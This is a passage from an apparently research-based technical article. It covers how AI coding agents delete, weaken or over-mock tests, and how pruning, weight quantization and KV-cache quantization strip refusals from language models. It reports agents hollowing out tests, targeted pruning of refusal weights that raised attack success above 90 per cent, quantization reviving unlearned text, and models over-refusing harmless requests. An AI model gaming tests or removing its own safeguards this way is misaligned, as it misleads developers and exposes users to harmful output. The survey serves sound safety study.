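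The most important explanation may be that people often delete tests for good reasons. Pinto and colleagues, cited by Milanese and colleagues, found that when a change to a program made a test fail, developers deleted the test more often than they repaired it, usually because the code it tested no longer existed. A count of deletions includes both this kind of maintenance and deletions meant to hide a failure. If agents skip the maintenance, they will delete fewer tests overall even if they sometimes hide failures.

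There is some evidence that agents do skip it. Shang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode on keeping tests up to date. The agents repaired failing tests but did worst on *stale* tests, which still pass but no longer check what the program now does, so the agent gets no signal that they need attention. The deletion gap in real projects fits this explanation, because it was smallest for tests of code that the same pull request had changed, where removing the code often forces the deletion.

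The low deletion rate is therefore good evidence that agents are not deleting tests from ordinary Java projects on a large scale, but weak evidence about what an agent does when the only thing keeping it from finishing is a test it can't satisfy. Neither finding shows whether the remaining tests still protect anything.

### Tests that remain but check nothing

A test's *oracle* is the part that decides whether the program behaved correctly. In the shop's test, the oracle is the line that checks for an error. A test without an oracle fails only if the program reports an error, so it would pass even if the price were minus 30 pounds.

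By this measure, the tests that agents added in Milanese and colleagues' study were slightly better than people's, since 6.4 per cent of the agents' tests had no oracle, compared with 10.6 per cent of people's. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers did not count checks made in separate helper functions, which people used more often. When agents modified an existing test, it lost its oracle in 0.79 per cent of cases, compared with 0.49 per cent for people. These losses were concentrated in a few projects. Agents lost oracles clearly more often than people did in seven projects, and clearly less often in none. The researchers concluded that their data did not show whether agents weaken tests more than people do.

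Most weakened tests still have an oracle, but a less strict one. Suppose a test expects two books to cost exactly 30 pounds, and an agent changes it to expect any price above zero. The test would then pass even if the shop charged 3 pounds. Milanese and colleagues would record this as one assertion removed and one added, the same as if the agent had made the test stricter. Agents removed or rewrote assertions about as often as people did, but that doesn't show how many of the new assertions were weaker.

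Mocks can empty a test in another way. They have a proper use: the shop's tests should replace the payment service with a mock so that they don't charge a real card. *Over-mocking* means replacing the very part that the test should check, as in this version:

```python
@patch("shop.place_order", side_effect=ValueError)
def test_rejects_negative_quantity(place_order):
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
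        place_order("Emma", -3)
```

The first line replaces the shop's order function with a mock that always raises an error. The test's name and oracle are unchanged, but it now passes whether or not the real function still checks the quantity.

Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in how often agents and people created mocks in new tests. The odds ratio was 0.85, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.61 to 1.19. Tests that created any mocks had about 1.5 each, whether agents or people wrote them. These figures leave out mocks shared by a whole group of tests, and they count the useful mock of a payment service the same as the useless mock of the order function.

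Measuring test *coverage*, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests, reveals only some of these faults. It could reveal the mocking in the shop's test, because the real order function never runs, but not the weaker assertion in the price test, because the same lines run either way. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 44.5 per cent of the code in the classes they exercised and people's tests covered 55.6 per cent, but only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

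Mutation testing checks a test more directly, by breaking the program on purpose. If a programmer removes the quantity check from a copy of the shop's code, the original test fails but the mocked one still passes.

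## Pruning and the loss of refusal

A pruning tool sets the weights with the lowest importance scores to zero. It normally doesn't look for the weights behind a language model's refusals, and nothing in the model's file marks them. Whether refusal survives depends partly on how the tool calculates the scores and what text it uses to calculate them.

### From Optimal Brain Damage to Wanda

The most direct way to score a weight is to delete it, measure how much the network's error rises, and put it back. Doing this for every weight takes far too long. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, a paper from around 1990, estimated the rise instead. They assumed that training had already brought the error to a minimum, so a small change to any weight could only raise the error or leave it the same. The rise then depends on how sharply the error curves upwards around the weight's current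 value. If w is the weight and h is that curvature (the second derivative of the error), the estimated rise, or *saliency*, is

½ × h × w².

A weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.5 has a saliency of 0.25. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 200 has a saliency of 1, so the smaller weight matters more.

Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits and has about 2,600 adjustable numbers, or weights. Their predictions matched the real rise in error until they had deleted about 800 weights, and after that the predictions were too low. One reason is that the formula scores each weight separately and adds up the results, so it misses cases where either of two weights can be deleted safely but not both, as with the shop's two safeguards against negative orders. When they retrained the network after deleting, they could remove about 1,500 weights with almost no rise in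 error. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, a follow-up, warns that pruning by size alone often removes the wrong weights.

Retraining is expensive for a model with billions of weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Wanda that does without it. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by a weight and adds up the results, so a weight's effect depends on its size and on the strength of its signal. Wanda runs the model on calibration data and gives each weight the score

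|w| × ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖, the *norm* of the input, is the square root of the sum of the squared signals over all tokens in the sample. It compares each weight only with the others that feed the same neuron, which form one row in the model's tables of weights, and removes the same share of every row.

The older formula gives the same ranking as Wanda if error is defined as the squared change in one neuron's output. The curvature is then 2‖x‖², so the saliency is w²‖x‖², the square of Wanda's score. But Le Cun and colleagues measured error on the network's task, whereas Wanda measures only how much each neuron's output would change on the calibration text.

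Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of web text from the C4 collection to prune half the weights of the largest Llama 2 model. Its average score on seven general tasks fell from 67.1 to 67.0 per cent. None of those tasks measures refusal.

### A weight that matters only for harmful requests

Suppose one row contains two weights, A and B, with the invented values below. B's input is strong when the model reads a harmful request and close to zero otherwise. The example averages the squared inputs instead of adding them up, which keeps the numbers small and doesn't affect the ranking.

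| Weight | Size | Input norm, ordinary text | Score | Input norm, one-tenth harmful requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 1.14 |

On ordinary text, B scores 0.06 and Wanda removes it, although it is the larger weight. If a tenth of the sample consists of harmful requests, on which B's input has a norm of 3, the overall norm becomes

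√(0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 3²) ≈ 0.95,

and B's score rises to 1.14, so B stays.

Because the formula squares the signals, even a few harmful requests noticeably affect the score. One harmful request among 128 equally long passages would raise B's score to about 0.32, which may or may not be enough to keep B, depending on the rest of the row. Wanda removes a fixed share of each row, so keeping B means removing some other weight. If only one of A and B can stay, Wanda now removes A.

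### What the calibration sample leaves out

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, measured how much the choice of calibration data affects ordinary abilities. They pruned 60 per cent of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT, a method that also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. With C4 as the calibration data, the model kept 60.7 per cent of its general ability but only 0.4 per cent of its coding ability. With an equal mix of general text, common-sense questions, code and mathematics, it kept 52.3 per cent of its coding ability and lost only one further percentage point of general ability.

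Testing only on common-sense questions would have missed this, because average accuracy on them differed by less than three points across four calibration samples. The choice of sample mattered less at lower *sparsity* (the share of weights removed) and less with Wanda, where the mix raised the share of coding ability kept from 1.3 to 14.7 per cent.

The researchers did not measure refusal. Their results make it plausible that a calibration sample without harmful requests puts refusal at risk, but the effect on refusal could be much larger or smaller than the effects they measured. Calibration data can't be the only cause of lost refusals, because some pruning methods use none, and refusals have disappeared even when the sample included harmful requests.

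### Removing whole blocks

*Depth pruning* removes whole blocks of a model, each with millions of weights. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, tested it on four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, small enough for a phone. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of the blocks, choosing those whose output differed least from their input. All four models then refused fewer of 100 unsafe prompts. Their refusal rates ranged from 66 to 97 per cent before pruning and from 29 to 51 per cent after.

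The calibration sample had 126 examples, including 21 from a set that mixed harmful and harmless requests, but this did not prevent the loss of refusal. One likely reason is that scoring whole blocks does not protect a few important weights in a block that otherwise does little.

Pruning damaged mathematics and the calling of software functions more than it damaged refusal. The models kept at most 7 per cent of their original scores in these two areas, so even a basic test would have shown that something was wrong. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases and did not check whether the other answers were harmful. Some of the requests that the models stopped refusing may have received useless answers, which are much less dangerous than instructions for a crime.

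### Light and heavy pruning

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) pruned LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, with Wanda. They had another language model judge whether each response to a harmful request was a coherent refusal, a coherent harmful answer or incoherent.

| Weights removed | Refused | Complied | Incoherent |
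|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 61.6% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 62.3% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% |

LLaVA's refusals fell slowly up to 30 per cent sparsity and then dropped sharply. But between 30 and 50 per cent, harmful answers became rarer too, because the model increasingly produced nonsense. The version at 30 per cent was the most dangerous in the table because it still worked and complied most often. The differences in compliance are small, though, and LLaVA refused fewer than half of the harmful requests even before pruning.

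Heavy pruning harms safety more in some models than in others. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing half the weights with Wanda raised the average attack success rate of all six vision-language models tested, by between 2.8 and 15.5 percentage points. The pruning method also mattered. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rate rose from 1.9 to 14.5 per cent with Wanda but only to 3.1 per cent with SparseGPT, although the two pruned versions differed by little more than one point on ordinary tasks.

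*Compressed but Compromised* reports that removing 10 to 30 per cent of the weights made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, while heavier compression made them more vulnerable. Pruning may sometimes damage the ability to produce harmful text before it damages refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives some support for this, reporting that models with safety training refused more often after researchers deliberately pruned the weights most involved in writing harmful answers.

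Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*. They removed the smallest 10 or 20 per cent of weights from six models, without calibration data, and tested each on 100 harmful prompts. The pruned models stopped refusing between 0 and 14 prompts that the original model had refused, and the researchers concluded that compression systematically weakens safety.

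Their own figures suggest a different reading, that light pruning mainly changed which prompts the models refused. They counted both the refusals that disappeared and all the prompts whose outcome changed in either direction, so subtracting the first count from the second gives the number of new refusals. When they removed 10 per cent of the weights of Llama 3.2 1B, 9 refusals disappeared and 11 new ones appeared. Across the 12 combinations of model and pruning level, the total number of refusals rose in six, stayed the same in three and fell in three, and it never changed by more than five. Such changes can matter a great deal to someone who relies on one particular refusal, and a comparison of overall refusal rates would not reveal them. However, the keyword test behind these counts was crude, since it treated any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal.

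### Do a few weights carry refusal?

Pruning would be most likely to remove refusal by accident if refusal depended on a small set of weights that did little else. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found such a set in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored every weight on two samples, one of refusals and one of ordinary instructions and answers. Each score was the weight multiplied by the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. They then took the weights that scored highest on refusals and left out those that also scored highly on ordinary answers.

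Removing this set, less than 3 per cent of the weights, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90 per cent. Average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the original 7-billion-weight model. When the researchers removed the top refusal weights, including the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 35 per cent, which shows that many of the weights that support refusal also support other tasks.

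Weights that matter for little besides refusals resemble weight B in the example, and a method calibrated on ordinary text could easily discard them. But Wei and colleagues selected these weights on purpose, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary pruning removes them.

Elluru and colleagues got a very different result with LLaVA. They ranked the model's parts by their involvement in refusal, which they tested by copying internal signals from a harmless request into the processing of a harmful one, one part at a time. Pruning half the weights in the 30 highest-ranked parts left a refusal rate of 32.5 per cent, almost the same as the average of 32.6 per cent for randomly chosen sets of 30 parts. Pruning the 51 lower-ranked parts instead reduced the refusal rate further, to 27.7 per cent, and 12.6 per cent of the answers were incoherent.

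The two findings can both be true. The parts in LLaVA were large, mostly whole layers of a certain type, and Wanda kept the higher-scoring half of the weights within each one. Wei and colleagues selected individual weights across the whole model and removed all the ones they selected. If each layer contains a few weights that matter for refusal, removing exactly those would severely damage refusal, while partly pruning any particular group of layers would do only moderate damage. The choice of model may also matter, because the Llama 2 chat models refused nearly all harmful requests before pruning and LLaVA did not.

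Studies of single neurons have also produced mixed results. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), switching off neurons identified as critical for safety raised the rate of misaligned answers by 13 per cent on average, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 2 per cent. Mathematical accuracy fell by 18 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for random neurons, which again suggests that safety and general ability share parts of the model. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), removing the top 50 safety neurons from Qwen3-4B changed the wording of its responses but produced no harmful content. The neuron that ranked first for safety in general played almost no part in responses to prompts about suicide, so a list of important neurons may depend heavily on which harmful requests the researchers used.

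Evidence indicates that removing a small set of weights can disable refusal in some models. It does not show that refusal depends only on that set, or that protecting the set would be enough to preserve refusal. Wei and colleagues tested a related form of protection, against further training. They froze the weights that scored highest for safety, up to 48 per cent of the model, and trained the rest on 50 ordinary examples. The attack success rate still reached 91 per cent, the same as with nothing frozen.

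### Adding harmful requests to the calibration data

The simplest remedy follows from the example of weights A and B. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of it. While the model is running, the method chooses which channels (groups of weights that share an input) to skip for each batch of requests. Beforehand, it records how active each channel is on harmful and on harmless prompts. If a new batch looks more like the harmful prompts, the method first keeps the channels that were most active on those prompts, then chooses the rest to keep by ordinary importance. With 30 per cent of channels pruned, Llama 2 7B refused 57 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent under the same kind of pruning without this protection.

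The protection depends on recognizing a harmful request before pruning, so it could fail if the request is disguised. It also assumes that channels active on harmful prompts support refusal, but some may help the model write the harmful answer. The pruned model agreed with the unpruned one on whether to refuse only about 74 per cent of the time.

### Putting weights back

Another remedy is to prune first and then restore the weights that refusal depends on. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* almost turns off the attention heads (parts of the model that relate words to one another) one at a time and selects those whose loss most changes the model's response to harmful requests. Within those heads, it restores deleted weights that score highly on a sample of refusals and at least moderately on ordinary examples.

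Restoring fewer than two in every 10,000 of the deleted weights recovered between 15 and 104 per cent of the lost safety in the six models pruned with Wanda, measured by how far the attack success rate fell back towards its original level. The model that recovered 104 per cent had lost less than three percentage points, so its absolute gain was small. The other five recovered less than 40 per cent. The results show that ordinary pruning had removed some weights that helped the models refuse. Usefulness changed little in most cases. It rose by about one point in Qwen2-VL and fell by about two in Llama 3.2 Vision, where the attack success rate fell by only one point.

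In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) restored lost weights in compressed form without using safety data. Their models control robots, so safety here means avoiding collisions and similar accidents. Pruning cut a navigation model's success rate from 43 per cent to zero and doubled its share of unsafe runs from 23 to 46 per cent. The researchers subtracted the pruned weights from the originals, kept the 500 strongest patterns in the difference for each layer, and added them back as a correction while the model ran. Success rose to 44 per cent and unsafe runs fell to 19 per cent. The correction gives up some of the memory and speed gained by pruning, and on robot-arm tasks it restored only part of the lost performance.

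### Retraining and over-refusal

Developers often retrain a pruned model briefly to repair it, and the mix of training examples partly determines how much it refuses. Dhoka and colleagues compared several mixes of about a million tokens each, using the original model's answers as examples. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are below. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the combined score, which averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered.

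| Version of the model | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Combined score, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 100% |
| Retrained on equal shares of six kinds of data | ≈99% | 59% | 96% |
| Retrained with more data for whatever pruning had damaged most | ≈68% | 9% | 109% |
| Retrained on a planned mix with no safety data | 50% | 6% | 99% |

The equal mix restored the refusals, along with the original model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. The mix without safety data produced a model that refused only about half of the unsafe prompts, but its combined score was almost the same as the original's. A developer who checked only that score would have concluded that safety had fully recovered.

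None of the retrained versions is best for every purpose. A tutoring app for children may need the high refusal rate, while a hospital's staff could find a model useless if it declined half of their harmless questions. Even after retraining on over four times as much data, split equally, the model still refused 52 per cent of harmless prompts. The retraining examples were the original model's answers, so they also passed on its over-refusal.

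### Spreading refusal before pruning

Some researchers try to make refusal harder to remove. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually remove the neurons that matter most for safety while training the model to refuse without them, so that other parts take over. Across four models, this cut the success rates of some attacks by up to 90 per cent and largely preserved general abilities. *NeuronGuard* (2026) similarly identifies the current safety neurons, switches them off and trains the rest, then repeats the process. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) also switches off random neurons during training, so that refusal doesn't come to depend on another small group of neurons.

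These methods try to increase the number of parts that would have to fail before the model answered a harmful request. They are mainly designed to resist an attacker who finds and removes the important neurons, so a model that withstands this attack still needs to be tested after ordinary pruning. That test should separately count refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests and incoherent answers, and compare the pruned model's responses to each prompt with the original model's.

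## Quantization and the loss of refusal

Quantization rounds a model's weights but keeps all of them, so whatever its refusals depend on remains, in less precise form. The model can still lose refusals, because rounding may undo a small change that training was meant to make, or change the outcome when the model was close to complying.

### How 4-bit rounding cancels a small change

A typical 4-bit format splits the weights into blocks of, say, 64 and spaces the available values to fit the largest weight in each block. Suppose that weight is 0.70 and the format has seven positive levels. The levels are then

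0.70 / 7 = 0.1

apart. If safety training moved another weight in the block from 0.234 to 0.246, the quantized model stores 0.2 either way. For that weight, the training might as well not have happened. An 8-bit format has 127 positive levels, about 0.0055 apart, so it would store the old weight as about 0.231 and the new one as about 0.248.

Rounding to 4 bits enlarges some small weight changes. A change from 0.246 to 0.258 crosses the midpoint between 0.2 and 0.3, so the stored weight jumps from 0.2 to 0.3, about eight times the real change. If the starting values are spread evenly, a change of 0.012 crosses a midpoint in about 12 per cent of weights and disappears in the rest.

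### Unlearning that comes undone

The clearest evidence of this effect comes from *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as private data or copyrighted books. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied six unlearning methods to models trained on news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantized the results. The table shows how closely the models could reproduce the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100, with one of the six methods:

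| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model behaved as if it had not been trained on the novels, but quantizing it to 4 bits recovered most of their text. Quantizing the model trained without the novels recovered none of it, so the unlearned model must still have stored the text in some form.

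After unlearning with methods that also try to preserve a model's other knowledge, models retained an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge before 4-bit quantization and 83 per cent after it. GPTQ and AWQ, more elaborate 4-bit methods that use calibration data, did no better than simple rounding at preventing this.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning usually takes very small steps to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Its learning rate, which sets the step size, is typically 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. The unlearned model therefore ends up close to the original once both are quantized.

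Their remedy, SURE, takes larger steps but changes only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With the method in the table, SURE reduced the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. It also lowered the 4-bit model's score on related knowledge the model was supposed to keep, from 51.3 to 35.5. With another unlearning method, SURE cut the score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2 even before quantization.

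Later unlearning methods have withstood quantization better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantization left verbatim recall of the novels almost unchanged, at 0.87. On the news articles, the score for answering questions about the forgotten material still rose by 9 points, to 28.8. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) traces the original failure to directions in which a tiny change to the weights restores the forgotten material. Its method looks for weights around which forgetting is less sensitive to such changes.

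Refusal may be similarly fragile wherever safety training changed the weights only slightly. But some models refuse more after quantization, so rounding must do more than cancel safety training.

### Decisions that were already close

A language model gives every possible next token a score and, in most safety tests, picks the one with the highest score. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. Suppose that, for a harmful request, the word that starts a refusal scores 5.1 and "Sure" scores 5.0. If rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the difference between them, the model switches to "Sure" about 31 per cent of the time. When someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris" may lead by 6 points, and no plausible rounding error changes the answer, so a test of ordinary knowledge barely detects the damage.

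The same errors can also turn compliance into refusal when the model only narrowly complied. If 80 harmful requests were just on the refusing side and 20 were equally close on the complying side, the model would lose about 25 refusals and gain about 6. With 50 on each side, the refusal rate would stay about the same, although nearly a third of the answers would change.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Storing the weights at 8 bits hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text, but it changed whether their answers were judged harmful for 3 to 10 per cent of 562 harmful requests. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful answers moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. At 4 bits, the judgement changed for 8 to 18.5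 per cent of requests.

Many refusal decisions are unstable even without quantization. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied only the random seed and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. For 14.3 per cent of 876 harmful prompts, behaviour fell below the paper's threshold for consistency.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Two studies from June 2026 disagree about whether ordinary quantization harms safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found severe losses of refusal that quality scores did not reveal. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that standard quantization usually does not harm safety.

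| | Kadadekar | Prasad and Pal |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 from 4 families, none above the 7-billion class | 9 from 6 families |
| Formats | GGUF from 16 bits to about 2; AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits | 16 bits; GPTQ at 8 bits; AWQ at 4 bits |
| Size | 51 pairs of model and format | 161 configurations, about 322,000 responses |
| Sampling | Fixed settings | Six temperatures from 0 to 1 |
| Judges | Gemma 3 12B, checked with Claude Sonnet 4 | Six models together |
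| Main result | Refusal fell by 11 to 68 points in 10 pairs while quality roughly held | 4-bit storage kept or lowered attack success in 7 of 9 models |

GGUF is a popular file format for running models on personal computers. Its variants have names such as Q4_K_M, where the number is the approximate bits per weight.

Kadadekar looked for what he called *hidden danger*, where a quantized version's quality was at most 2 points below the original's but its refusal rate was at least 10 points lower. Nine versions met this definition, and a tenth met a looser one that allowed quality to fall by up to 5 points:

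| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
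| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions are in this table, but they come from only four models, so they are not seven independent failures. Both 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost quality as well as refusal, which an ordinary test would have caught.

The quality gains at the top of the table are spurious. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, a working report with the same figures, attributes Llama 3.2 1B's gains to degenerate, repetitive output that happened to score well. A developer who relied on the score would have approved a model that had become worse at its ordinary work and stopped refusing.

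Prasad and Pal found clear harm mainly in SmolLM3-3B, the model with the weakest safety before quantization. The success rate of attacks on it rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent at 4 bits. They considered temperature a larger risk, because it made vulnerable models' decisions much less consistent even when average attack success changed little. Quantization and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

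### What may explain the difference

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Six of Kadadekar's 51 pairs are unquantized or lightly quantized baselines, so the ten bad cases are 22 per cent of the other 45. Prasad and Pal's two exceptions are also 22 per cent of their nine models. Only three of Kadadekar's 34 quantized GGUF versions appear in the table, all at about 2 or 3 bits, levels that Prasad and Pal did not test. Prasad and Pal also tested GPTQ only at 8 bits, whereas Kadadekar's largest loss came from GPTQ at 4 bits.

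The results conflict mainly on 4-bit AWQ, where three of Kadadekar's five versions show hidden danger. Model size may explain part of the conflict, since the largest losses were in models with fewer than 3 billion weights. Weak safety before quantization, which Prasad and Pal's results suggest as a cause, is a less convincing explanation because Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by 68 points, so it must have originally refused at least 68 per cent of harmful requests.

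The two studies also counted different things. Kadadekar's judges had to label each answer as either a refusal or compliance. Repetitive nonsense is not a refusal, so it can lower the refusal rate, but it may not count as a successful attack. This difference could matter a great deal for the small Llama model.

Kadadekar measured refusals both by matching phrases and by asking a judge model, and the two methods differed by as much as 65 points on one version. By the judge's labels, the largest changes in refusal were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, which are somewhat smaller than the largest in the table but far too large to dismiss as a problem of wording. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first judge on 89.9 per cent of them, and its labels changed none of the ten classifications.

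Calibration data could also contribute to the loss of refusal, because AWQ and GPTQ use it to decide how to round. Neither study varied this data, so its effect is unknown.

### The same size of error, different effects

Kaya's experiments suggest that the disagreement also arises because two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. He tested the models in two ways. In the *forced start*, he supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of the 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued it. In the *free start*, the model generated its answers to 400 jailbreak prompts from the first token.

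| Change at 4 bits (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Compliance, free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes are statistically significant. With human labels, the rise for Qwen2.5-3B was much larger, at 19.4 points, but had a wide margin of error. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so it had not simply become safer.

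Kaya tested whether any error of this size would have had the same effect by taking the difference between each rounded weight and the original, then using these errors to build further versions of the models. Six versions kept the overall size of the errors but either shuffled them within each block or replaced them with random noise. On average, these versions barely changed behaviour, by +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama. Reversing the sign of the real errors moved each model the opposite way, though neither reversal was significant on its own. Halving the errors in Llama still lowered compliance by 5.8 points, with almost no change in how well it predicted ordinary text.

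The direction of the shift depends on the pattern of rounding errors. A narrow margin explains why a decision can flip, but not which way most decisions will go. Individual random versions of Llama moved by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, though this range is a rough estimate because it comes from only six versions.

Kaya and Kadadekar both tested Llama 3.2 3B with AWQ. In Kadadekar's test, refusal fell by 23 points, while in Kaya's the quantized model complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original. They used different prompts and measures, so the comparison is not exact, but knowing the quantization method is clearly not enough to tell how safe a model is. Their results for Q4_K_M agree better. Kaya found no significant shift in the two models he tested with it, and Kadadekar's judge recorded changes in refusal of at most 2.7 points in six models, though he still rejected one of the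 six because of his wider safety checks.

All these results come from small models, and Kadadekar warns against applying his to models with 13 billion weights or more.

### What changes inside the model

Researchers have looked inside quantized models for an early sign of lost refusals. They compute a *refusal direction* by subtracting the model's average internal signals on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the signals makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

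Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, located the refusal direction in two Llama chat models after compression. The best combination of layer and token for reading it was unchanged in all four quantized versions but different in four of five pruned versions. They suggest that this helps explain why quantization usually harms safety less than pruning.

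But refusals can disappear while the direction stays almost the same. In all of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions, including those that had lost most of their refusals, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was above 0.97, where 1 means identical. The angle between them was therefore at most about 14 degrees.

Quantization can make a model stop refusing a request without changing its refusal direction, because the direction does not show how far the request pushes the model along it. Suppose a model refuses when a request pushes it at least 1.5 units along the direction, and some request pushes it 2.0 units. If quantization reduces that push by 0.8, to 1.2, the model no longer refuses. Kaya found an average reduction of 0.80 in 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start, which is consistent with the finding that this model continued harmful answers more often. However, another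 4-bit format reduced the push by 0.61 and a version with random errors reduced it by 0.66, and neither made the model more compliant.

Kadadekar also compared rounding errors across neurons. He called a neuron safety-associated if it was among the 5 per cent in its layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. The same was true in versions that kept their refusals, so this difference cannot be used to identify the dangerous versions.

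*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking, before a model writes its first word, whether its internal signals distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that merely sound alarming. A quantized model that answers dangerous requests may still make this distinction, or it may have lost it. These are different faults, but they may produce the same text.

### Rounding the cache

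A server can also quantize its *KV cache*, which is separate from the model file. For each token of a conversation, a model computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The server stores them in the cache to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation, the cache can take up most of the memory, so many operators store it in fewer bits.

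Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested the effect on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They left the weights unchanged and counted how many requests the models complied with after originally refusing them. They also tracked *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8 per cent of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8 per cent at 2 bits. Qwen2.5 7B began to collapse at 6 bits, but its perplexity rose about 1,800-fold, which would have made the problem obvious. In contrast to Mistral, Llama 3.1 lost only 1.7 per cent of its refusals at 3 bits, although its perplexity rose sharply.

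Storing the cache in 8 bits isn't always safe either. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen2.5 7B lost 30.3 per cent of its refusals with one 8-bit format and 7.1 per cent with a more precise one. In a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit levels, it lost only 0.2 per cent. Whether a model refuses a request can therefore depend on how the server stores the cache, even when the model file is the same.

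Xu and colleagues attribute many of the losses to channels (positions in the lists of keys and values) sharing a scale. Suppose one channel reaches 70 and a second channel, which matters for refusal, never exceeds 0.7. With seven positive levels and a shared scale, the step is 10, so every value in the second channel rounds to zero. If each channel has its own scale, the second channel's step is 0.1 and most of its information survives.

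To find out whether separate scales would help, they quantize the cache in the most sensitive layer in both ways and calculate

1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with a shared scale).

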